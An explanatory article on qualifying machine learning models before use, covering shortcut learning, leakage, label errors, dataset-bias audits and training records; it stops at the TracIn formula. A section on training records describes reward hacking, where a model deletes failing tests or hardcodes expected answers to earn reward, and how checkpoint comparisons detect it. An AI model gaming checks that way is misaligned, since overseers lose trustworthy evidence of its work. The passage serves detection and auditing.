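# Qualifying machine learning models before use: checks of data, training records, learned features and unexpected trends

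## What does it mean to qualify a learned model, and why is a good test score not enough?

Qualifying a machine learning model means examining it after training, and before it is used, to decide whether it is fit for a stated purpose, such as flagging chest X-rays for a radiologist, ranking job applicants or answering patients' questions. People act on the model's output in all of these uses, so an error can harm someone's health or keep them from getting a job. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) uses the word "assurance" for the wider activity of producing evidence that a model is safe enough for its intended use. A high test score is not enough evidence on its own, because a model can earn one for reasons that have nothing to do with the task.

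### Learning from examples

A programmer who wrote a pneumonia detector by hand would have to state what pneumonia looks like. In machine learning, developers instead collect X-rays and label each one "sick" or "healthy". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions, called parameters. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the patient is sick.

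Training begins with parameters that give poor answers. A formula called the loss scores each answer, using the model's estimated probability p that the patient is sick. For a sick patient the loss is usually −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0; for a healthy patient it is −log(1 − p). The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss over a batch of images, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next batch, thousands of times. The model can learn to use any feature (a property of the input, or a pattern inside the model, that the output can depend on) that lowers the loss, because nothing in this procedure refers to lungs.

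A large model can also fit its training examples by memorising them, which is useless for new patients. To guard against this, developers split their data at random into three parts. They train on the largest, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions of the model, and keep the third (the held-out test set) for a final test. Accuracy on the held-out images estimates accuracy on new ones. For accuracy a on n images, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), so a score of 95% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate and its standard error are valid only if the new images come from the same source as the old ones, in the same proportions.

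### What the word borrows from engineering

Engineers first used the word qualification for hardware. NASA's *Payload Test Requirements* (2023), a standard for spacecraft equipment, requires a qualification test to show that equipment still works after exposure to conditions harsher than those expected in flight. A thermal vacuum test, for instance, goes at least 10 °C beyond the hottest and coldest temperatures engineers expect. A milder acceptance test, which stops at the expected limits, checks for manufacturing defects in equipment whose design is already qualified. A held-out test set is closer to an acceptance test, because it covers expected conditions with no margin beyond them.

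The space shuttle Challenger accident is the standard warning about operating outside the tested range. SEBoK's *Qualification (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering, recounts that on the night before the 1986 launch somebody asked whether the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, were qualified between 40 and 90 °F, and nobody answered. The forecast was 29 °F. The launch went ahead, and seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who decided to launch did not know that the contractor had at first advised in writing against launching below 53 °F. The lack of evidence that the seals would hold at 29 °F was reason enough to call off the launch, even without proof that they would fail.

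In *Drug Development Tool Qualification Programs*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines qualification as a conclusion that holds within a stated context of use. The developer of a learned model can also state a use, such as "adult chest X-rays from these three emergency departments, on these scanners, with a radiologist reading every image afterwards", and an examiner can collect evidence for that use only. Engineering margins are harder to apply to learned models, because nobody knows at the outset which conditions matter to an image model, whereas an engineer knows that temperature matters to a seal and whether heat or cold is the danger.

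### A model that reads the tag

Suppose a developer has 1,000 X-rays, 500 of sick patients and 500 of healthy ones. Most of the sick patients came from a hospital whose staff put a small tag in the corner of the image, so the tag appears on 95% of the sick patients' images and 5% of the healthy patients' images. The developer trains a model, which learns to classify images only by the tag, and then tests it on another 1,000 images collected in the same way.

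| Group in the test set | Images | Model's output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tag | 475 | sick | 475 |
| Sick, no tag | 25 | healthy | 0 |
| Healthy, tag | 25 | sick | 0 |
| Healthy, no tag | 475 | healthy | 475 |

The model is right on 950 of 1,000 images, a score of 95%, but wrong on all 50 exceptions. Suppose it is then used at a new hospital that tags every image and has the same share of sick patients. It would label every patient "sick", so its accuracy would be 50%, with a false alarm for every healthy patient. At a hospital that tags no images, accuracy would also be 50%, but the model would miss every sick patient.

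The link between tag and disease is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the data but for reasons unrelated to the task. The tag is the confounder, the feature behind that correlation. A model that has learned to use the correlation has a shortcut. The difference between the first hospitals and the new one is a distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differ from the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, here 0%.

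A second model that does read the lungs might get 90% right in all four groups. It would score five points lower than the tag reader on this test set, so a developer who chose by test score would discard it. Collecting more images in the same way would not help. With 100,000 of them, the tag reader would still score about 95%, with a smaller margin of error, but that score would still be wrong for the new hospital.

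This is why a test set can share the training set's fault. A random split puts the tags in every part in the same proportions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation data often share the correlation too, so neither the choice between versions nor the final test exposes the shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those pictures: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the objects changed places, so it had learned position. Test pictures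 with the original layout could not have revealed this, however many were used, because all three rules fit them.

The problem is commonly named after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission looked for trickery and correctly found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans needed to see a questioner who knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. The questioner tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when they reached it, and Hans stopped there. The commission had been looking for fraud, and this cue was found only when Pfungst changed the conditions.

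A spurious correlation in the training data does not always become a shortcut for the model. *SpurBreast* (2025) reports on models trained on breast MRI datasets in which one irrelevant property was correlated with the label. When the property was the scanner's magnetic field strength, models reached near-perfect accuracy in validation but only about 50% in testing. When it was the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, test accuracy fell but stayed above 70%. A correlation in the data is therefore a reason to check whether the model itself relies on it.

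### The pneumonia detector

The tag example is a simplified version of a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on held-out patients from the same two sites and on patients from a third source, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the held-out patients and 0.815 on the Indiana patients. With the threshold set to detect at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test, the network correctly classified 71% of the pneumonia-free images from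 the held-out patients and 23% of those from Indiana.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Removing it would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because most regions of an NIH image were each sufficient to identify the source.

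An experiment in the same study gives the best evidence that this mattered. The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia at 5% overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on held-out patients and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, which strengthened the spurious correlation between hospital and pneumonia, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

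There is good reason to think the pneumonia model relied on recognising the hospital, but this is inferred from its scores, because the network shown to recognise hospitals was a different one. Later accounts simplify this. Geirhos and colleagues write that the model predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", and Delzer and Bender say it relied on hospital markers instead of lung pathology. Yet when the model was tested within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help, it still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it had learned something else as well. That may not have been only pneumonia, because wards and the emergency department at Mount Sinai used different scanners and had different rates of the disease. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the 3,807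 images there showed pneumonia. Even with these caveats, 0.931 is not a sound forecast of the model's score at a new hospital.

### Shortcuts that travel, and shortcuts in text

A test at an outside hospital exposes a model that relies on the tag, but it may not expose one that relies on a confounder present everywhere. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on the X-ray. A model that detects drains will therefore do well at hospital after hospital but miss newly arrived patients who have no drain yet, the patients a detector is meant to find. Zech and colleagues warned that such a model might generalise well and still have little clinical use.

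In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a pneumothorax model had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Their own classifier, built on the newer medical model MedCLIP, had a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. However, some of their drain labels were wrong. They checked five images by eye, and three labelled "no drain" had a visible drain. Errors like these mix the two groups and can hide part of a gap.

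Worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, can directly reveal reliance on a confounder, provided that somebody has labelled the confounder. The experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) starts with 1,152 training X-rays in which the presence of a chest drain perfectly predicts pneumothorax. The test set has 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain, and the paper reports the accuracy for the worst group. This score is imprecise because a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

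Text has its own tags. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a language model to detect fake news on a collection of Urdu articles where the fake ones averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. On held-out articles from that collection it scored 0.929 on F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1. Haroon then ran it on 13,388 articles from another collection, half of them real, with both kinds averaging 160 to 170 words. The model classed 13,350 as fake. This is the hospital that tags every image over again: by the standards of the first collection every article was long. (The two collections differ in subject matter too, so length is the likeliest cause and perhaps not the only one.)

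A large language model can reach a right answer without using the skill that the question was meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge to check leading models' solutions to hard science questions. Depending on the model, the judge classed between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct as products of guessing, enumeration or numerical search rather than the intended derivation. Ren and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the judge caught only 61% of the cases that human experts had marked. It also disagreed with the experts on about a quarter of all solutions. Whether such an answer is a fault depends on the stated use. For example, one question asked for six consecutive primes with a given product, and the model took the sixth root and searched nearby. This method is fine for someone who only wants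 the primes, but it is a problem if the score is meant to measure skill in number theory.

### What an examiner can look at

An audit is a structured examination of a model, its data or its development, by the model's makers or by outsiders. An auditor of the tag reader could start by asking what a model might have learned from the data. Counting tags against diagnoses would reveal the 475 and the 25 before any model exists, but only if someone had thought to record the tags.

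Training records are the data versions, settings, loss curves and intermediate copies of the model that developers keep. They provide evidence of how and when the model developed its behaviour. In the *SpurBreast* experiments with field strength and vertical alignment, validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few passes through the data. Such a high score so early in training suggests that the model has learned a shortcut, although some tasks are easy to learn without one.

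Examining learned features means finding out what this particular model's output depends on. Some methods score how much each part of an image contributes to the output, and others examine the network layer by layer. A simpler method is to paint over the tag and see whether the output changes. A positive result shows that the model itself has the fault, which counting tags cannot show.

The remaining source of evidence is the model's behaviour under the conditions of the stated use. This includes the held-out score, scores by group and scores from other hospitals. Ashmore and colleagues say the final test data should be produced independently of the training data and may include cases chosen to check a particular requirement. For the tag reader, a few dozen untagged images of sick patients would be enough for such a check.

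Which of these checks an auditor can use depends on their access to the model. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a company's own teams usually have white-box access, which includes the model's internals and training process, while outside researchers mostly have black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. An outsider could still discover that the X-ray model relies on the tag by giving it the same X-ray with and without the tag, but they would first have to suspect the tag.

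## What faults can be found in the data before a model is trained?

An auditor can check a dataset before anyone trains the final model on it, when faults are still easy to fix. It makes sense to start with where the data came from, because later checks depend on knowing this. For example, an auditor can't tell whether a label is wrong without knowing what it was supposed to mean.

### Origin and documentation

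Good documentation records who collected the examples, where and when, what they left out, what each label means, who assigned it, and how the files were later processed. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes problems caused by missing documentation. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for software that classifies documents, contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and form. The pages became public through litigation against US tobacco companies. The collection's 2015 release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write definitions before they could check the labels. Other researchers had already used receipts and business cards to test how models handle documents outside the 16 categories, although RVL-CDIP files receipts under "budget" and business cards under "resume".

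The collection contains only images, so developers of models that read text have to extract the text with character-recognition software. Larson and Leach found that the choice of software changed a model's accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points, yet three of the 23 papers that relied on such software did not name what they used. The two also found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 Social Security numbers.

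### Duplicates

For this task, duplicates include both two scans of the same page and two invoices printed on the same form, because a model can recognise an invoice by its layout. Software that compares image fingerprints misses many of these pairs, since scanner noise or a different entry in a box changes the fingerprint. Larson and Leach used a neural network to find the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the candidates closely by matching points in the images and shared stretches of text. On 1,472 pairs that they had judged by hand, this method found 82.9% of the true duplicates and marked no other pairs as duplicates. They found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate in the training set, which is a low estimate because the method misses some duplicates.

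The figure for the validation set was almost the same, 35.4%, so a new random split would not help. The developer has to remove the duplicates, or keep all copies of a page on the same side of the split.

Models trained on RVL-CDIP scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on test pages without a detected duplicate. Those pages might have been harder, so Larson and Leach also tested models that had never trained on the collection. The scores of the image models in this second group changed by only −0.1 to +1.4 points, which suggests that the duplicates caused the drop. The evidence is weaker for text, because the scores of four language models that read the extracted text changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points.

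Duplicates can also expose wrong labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes images that appear more than once in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a different label each time. Unless the photograph shows several objects, at most one of those labels is right.

### Leakage

Duplicates are one form of leakage, which *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answer that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually inflates the test score, because the relationship will be absent where the model is used. The paper distinguishes eight kinds of leakage.

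| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The developer tests the model on its training examples |
| Joint preprocessing | The developer fills gaps in the records with averages that include the test patients |
| Joint feature selection | The developer chooses the most predictive genes using all patients, then splits the data |
| Duplicates | Copies of one page are in both the training and the test set |
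| Illegitimate feature | The inputs for predicting high blood pressure include blood-pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | The training set has records from after the period in the test set |
| Dependent samples | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets |
| Biased test sample | A test of autism detection leaves out the borderline cases |

Selecting features using both the training and test data can produce a good test score from pure noise. Suppose a developer has 10,000 random measurements for each of 50 patients and keeps the 20 measurements that best match the diagnosis across all 50. With so many to choose from, some will match well by chance. They will also seem to work on ten "held-out" patients, because the developer used those patients' data to select them.

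Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their latest count, from May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, is 648 papers across 30 fields. The count depends on what reviewers looked for, so it does not give a rate for science as a whole. One review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The true total is probably much higher. According to AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, researchers in many fields who look for leakage systematically find it in most of the studies they sample.

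An auditor needs the code and data to find many of these errors. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers reporting that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. They propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which developers must argue that each kind of leakage is absent. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers broader reporting standards for science that uses machine learning.

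Dependent samples also make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose a test set has 1,000 video frames, 100 from each of ten operations, and a model gets 95% right. The formula for independent examples gives a standard error of 0.7 points. If errors on frames from the same operation have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 times larger, and the standard error is about 4.9 points. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on surgical videos that ignoring this dependence can understate uncertainty and change which algorithm ranks first.

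### Wrong labels

Checking every label by hand takes a long time. Seven student volunteers needed about two years to review the 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP. A procedure from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, selects the labels most worth checking. It does need a trained model, but only a temporary one:

1. Split the data into four parts, train a model on three and record its predicted probabilities for the fourth. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
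2. Set a threshold for each class. For class j, this is the average probability of j over all the examples labelled j.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and take the most probable one. Count the example in a table by its given label and this class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out.
4. Scale each row of the table to the full number of examples with that label. The share of the total where the given label and the model's class differ is the estimated rate of wrong labels.
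5. Rank the examples by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Send those with the lowest values to human reviewers.

Suppose 500 X-rays labelled "sick" have an average probability of sickness of 0.7, and 500 labelled "healthy" have an average probability of health of 0.9. These averages are the thresholds. An image labelled "sick" is a confident disagreement if its probability of health is 0.93, but not if it is 0.85, because it then reaches neither threshold. If the first row of the table has 400 agreements and 20 disagreements, scaling gives 500 × 20/420, or about 24 wrong labels. If the second row has 440 and 10, scaling gives about 11. The estimated error rate is then 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%.

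The thresholds correct for a model's tendency to be more confident about some classes than others. The procedure also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For example, a leopard picture is more likely to get the label "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard picture is equally likely to get the label "jaguar".

This procedure can mislead an auditor who is looking for shortcuts. In the hospital tag example, suppose the temporary model learns to use the tag and gives tagged images a 0.95 probability of sickness and untagged ones 0.05. Both thresholds are then 0.905, and the procedure flags all 50 exceptions as confident disagreements, although every label is right. Deleting them would make the tag a perfect predictor and remove the only examples that could expose the shortcut. A person should therefore review the flagged examples before any are deleted.

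Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio. Five paid online workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a sample. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The resulting error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches, with an average of at least 3.3%. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, confident learning flagged 5,440 and the workers confirmed 2,916, or 5.8% of the set.

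The ImageNet figure was far too low. When experts checked 1,000 of the unflagged photographs, they judged 16% of them mislabelled, which put the overall rate near 20%. However, more than half of that 16% were photographs with two valid labels, so the error rate depends heavily on how "wrong" is defined. Leaving such photographs out of both groups brings the estimate to about 11%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) has since relabelled the whole validation set. It found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes.

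Wrong test labels can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On the ImageNet photographs whose labels reviewers corrected, NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The ranking on the full test set barely changed, but Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of correctable wrong labels rose from about 3% to 9%.

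Collections of difficult cases need particular care because the examples that models seem to get wrong include mislabeled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult photographs, have a wrong label.

Later tests show that confident learning is useful but that its results vary. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), it estimated an error rate of 34.7% for a 100-class image set where the true rate was 41.3%, and 84% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On food photographs, between 46% and 80% of the flagged labels were wrong. Errors are harder to find when labels mark the position of each object in a picture. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that one method found at most 41.5% of the real errors and that most of its flags were false alarms. The methods tested also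 did worse on real errors than earlier work with artificial errors had suggested.

Systematic errors are the hardest for these methods to find because the model learns them. Larson and Leach found that 10.5% of RVL-CDIP's labels were wrong, including 31.3% of its letter labels. Most of the pages they relabelled from the letter category were actually memos. They also found that LayoutLMv3, a leading document model trained on the original labels, predicted the original wrong label for 75.8% of the 1,166 test pages with a corrected label. Comparing labels with such a model's predictions would miss most of these errors.

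Having people check a random sample avoids this problem. An earlier sample of 16,000 RVL-CDIP training pages had an error rate of 8.1%. When reviewers later checked all the training pages and counted errors the same way, the rate was 9.0%. Correcting the labels is a separate task, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can introduce new errors.

### Missing groups

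To look for missing groups, an auditor lists the people and conditions that the stated use will include, then counts the examples of each. The auditor should also count combinations, because a dataset can have many sick patients and many untagged images but hardly any untagged images of sick patients.

The documents in RVL-CDIP all date from 2006 or earlier, come from one industry, and were almost all scanned from paper. Its test set has the same gaps as its training set. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 pages from other sources, mostly newer, that clearly belonged to the same categories. Seven image models scored 88.7% to 92.8% on the RVL-CDIP test set but 61.4% to 71.2% on these pages. Label errors also lowered the scores, since training on the corrected labels raised them to between 73.1% and 86.9%.

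### Attributes that give away the label

The hospital tag was dangerous because it was linked to the diagnosis and visible to the model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a procedure that measures both properties for every attribute in a dataset's records, such as a patient's age or the year of an image. An attribute's utility is how much information it provides about the label, and its detectability is how well a model can infer it from the input.

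Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left once A is known. In the tag example, half the patients are sick, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a tag reduces the uncertainty to 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits. Drenkow and colleagues normalise the result and adjust it for chance, so that an unrelated attribute scores about 0 and one that matches the label exactly scores 1. A yes-or-no attribute that matched the diagnosis for 63% of these patients would score about 0.05.

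To estimate detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train separate models to predict the attribute from the input. They divide the data into parts and predict the attribute in each part with a model trained on the others, so no model makes predictions for examples it was trained on. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the true values, again normalised.

A model might guess the attribute by diagnosing the patient. In *Data AUDIT*, the forerunner of G-AUDIT, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by labelling some skin images as having an imaginary mark, more often the malignant ones, while leaving the images unchanged. Networks predicted the mark well above chance because they could recognise malignancy. When the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the mark's detectability was indistinguishable from zero.

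G-AUDIT trains a separate predictor within each diagnosis when the disease affects how the image looks. Separating the data by label would be a mistake when the input determines the label, because it can create correlations that do not exist in the full data. For example, suppose that injury and disease are unrelated but both cause deaths. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease.

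Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones. They excluded images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
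| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size present the greatest risk, ahead of the attributes that a bias check would normally start with. They can indicate which camera or clinic produced an image. The networks could still infer an image's original height after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The utility of zero for skin colour means that skin colour and malignancy were unrelated in these records. It does not show that the dataset represents dark skin well, because utility would also be zero if every patient had the same skin colour.

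Drenkow and colleagues also estimated a worst-case loss of about 0.2 in AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia detector. They added an artificial mark that a model could always detect, and adjusted how often it matched the diagnosis to give it a chosen utility, rather than measuring the loss for year or height directly. They trained a model on the marked images and tested it twice, once with the mark linked to the diagnosis as in training, and once with the link reversed, so that every benign image had the mark and no malignant image did. When the mark had the same utility as year and image size, AUC was about 0.2 lower in the reversed test. A real clinic is unlikely to reverse the link completely, so the figure is an approximate upper limit for a single attribute rather than a forecast of performance.

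The Data AUDIT experiments give some reason to trust the two measures. Pavlak and colleagues added visible changes to skin images, using 36 combinations of the type of change and the strength of its link with the diagnosis. Their test detected the change in 32 of them. The four it missed all involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Among changes with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses.

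G-AUDIT also works on text. Drenkow and colleagues used it to examine 5,201 short passages from hospital records, labelled for whether doctors had used stigmatising language, such as doubting what a patient "claims". The three tasks concerned patients' credibility, their compliance with advice, and their appearance or demeanour. For compliance and appearance, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. That does not rule out unequal treatment, because the specialties' patients differed in race and sex. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

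The intensive-care dataset had 34,386 patient records with 40 features and was used to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as temperature, which were recorded as a placeholder value. Drugs and ventilator use were also highly detectable. For some attributes, the estimated worst-case loss reached 0.2 in AUC. Deciding which of these attributes are faults takes medical judgement. Ventilator use is a sign of severe illness and may be a legitimate input, whereas a missing temperature may only reflect how a ward keeps its records.

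### From a risk in the data to a fault in the model

G-AUDIT examines attributes one at a time, so it can miss two attributes that reveal the label only in combination. Suppose one hospital uses scanner A for its sick patients and scanner B for its healthy ones, and another hospital does the opposite. Hospital and scanner would each have zero utility, but together they would reveal every diagnosis.

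High scores do not show that a particular model uses an attribute either. In RVL-CDIP, about 92% of the pages have identification codes that the parties in the tobacco litigation stamped on them. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of the codes alone, and it chose the right category for 69.2% of the test pages, against about 6% for guessing. They then erased the codes from the test pages and tested models that had been trained on pages with the codes. The accuracy of Donut, a publicly available model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Seven image models lost 3.1 to 4.8 percentage points, and a simple text classifier lost 0.1. The models relied on the codes to very different degrees, although the codes were in the training data of all of them, and only an experiment on each model could show this.

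The image models' losses shrank to between 0.5 and 1.5 points when Larson and Leach trained and tested them with corrected labels. The models had used the codes mostly to reproduce labels that the page's content did not support, so correcting the labels also reduced the problem with the codes.

All of these checks require that somebody has already recorded the attribute. RVL-CDIP came with no list of its codes, although its file names contained the same numbers. Larson and Leach had to mark the codes by hand on 11,200 pages before they could train software to find the rest. They knew to look for the codes because earlier researchers had applied explanation methods to trained classifiers and noticed that the codes were often highly relevant to the output.

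## What can the records of training show?

Checking the data shows what a model could learn. During training, the developer can record what the model learns and when. Nobody can reconstruct most of these records afterwards, so the developer has to decide before training which ones to keep.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Data versions | Which examples the model trained on, in what order, and who or what produced them |
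| Settings | The size of each training step, the random seed and everything else a developer needs to repeat the run |
| Loss curve | Sudden drops or bumps, which can mark the moment when the model learns something new |
| Scores at checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) | When a behaviour first appeared, because an auditor can run a new test on an old copy |
| Reward curve | Whether the model's reward is growing while the real quality of its work is not |
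| Transcripts | What the model did to earn its reward |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a 2022 experiment by Olsson and colleagues in which checkpoints showed when an ability appeared. A language model that reads "A B C A B" should predict C, because C followed A B the first time. Early checkpoints could not do this. The ability appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. In the same period, the loss curve had a small bump, and a component formed that looks back to the earlier occurrence. To test whether this component caused the change, the researchers altered the network so that the component could form more easily. Single-layer models, which otherwise never develop the ability, then gained it, and deeper models gained it earlier.

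Curves like these are more useful for explaining the past than for giving warnings. Barez and colleagues point out that in nearly all studies of early-warning signs, the researchers already knew what the model had learned and then searched old checkpoints for hints of it. Training also involves chance. Runs that differ only in their random seed usually develop abilities at similar stages, but some differ substantially.

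### Reward that rises while quality falls

Large language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns them into assistants, often through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task, its tools and its scoring code are together called an environment, and one attempt is called an episode.

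Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. Suppose an environment rewards the model when a program passes all its tests. The model can fix the program, but it can also delete the failing tests or write the expected answers into the code. All three earn the same reward, so the developer cannot tell them apart from the reward curve. The developer needs a measure of quality that is not part of the reward, such as hidden tests or human review of the code. If reward rises from 0.7 to 0.9 between two checkpoints while the share of programs that reviewers accept falls from 60% to 40%, the model has probably found a hack.

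Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can reveal a fall in quality that an average over the whole run might hide. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Abahana and colleagues classified the changes between successive checkpoints of models trained on human feedback. They counted a change as reward hacking if reward stayed high while an outside measure of quality fell, and as a collapse if both fell. They also predicted future reward hacking from other training records, including how varied the model's outputs were and how far its behaviour had drifted. The predictions had an AUC of 0.82, which is high enough to help choose checkpoints to inspect but too low to replace inspection.

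### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

When an auditor finds a fault, the obvious way to test whether a training example contributed to it is to train the model again without that example. Repeating this for every example would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the result with calculus instead. For a training example z and a test example z′, the influence is:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

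L is the loss, and its gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The method assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the slopes of all the examples cancel out. Giving z slightly more weight shifts this minimum, and the parameters move to the new one nearby. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average loss curves in each direction. The parameters move less where the curve is steeper, so the formula uses the inverse of H. Multiplying this movement by the gradient for z′ gives the change in the test loss per unit of added weight. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so it would change the loss on z′ by about −I/n.

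In this original form, the method works poorly on neural networks. Barez and colleagues explain that training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, and that H often has no usable inverse. Newer versions replace H with an approximation that always has an inverse, and researchers have applied them to language models with billions of parameters.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid H altogether by following the training run. When the model trains on z, its parameters move by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size. This lowers the loss on z′ by about η∇L(z) · ∇L(z′). The dot means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up. Their method, TracIn, adds these products over the saved checkpoints w₁, w₂ and so on:

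TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)

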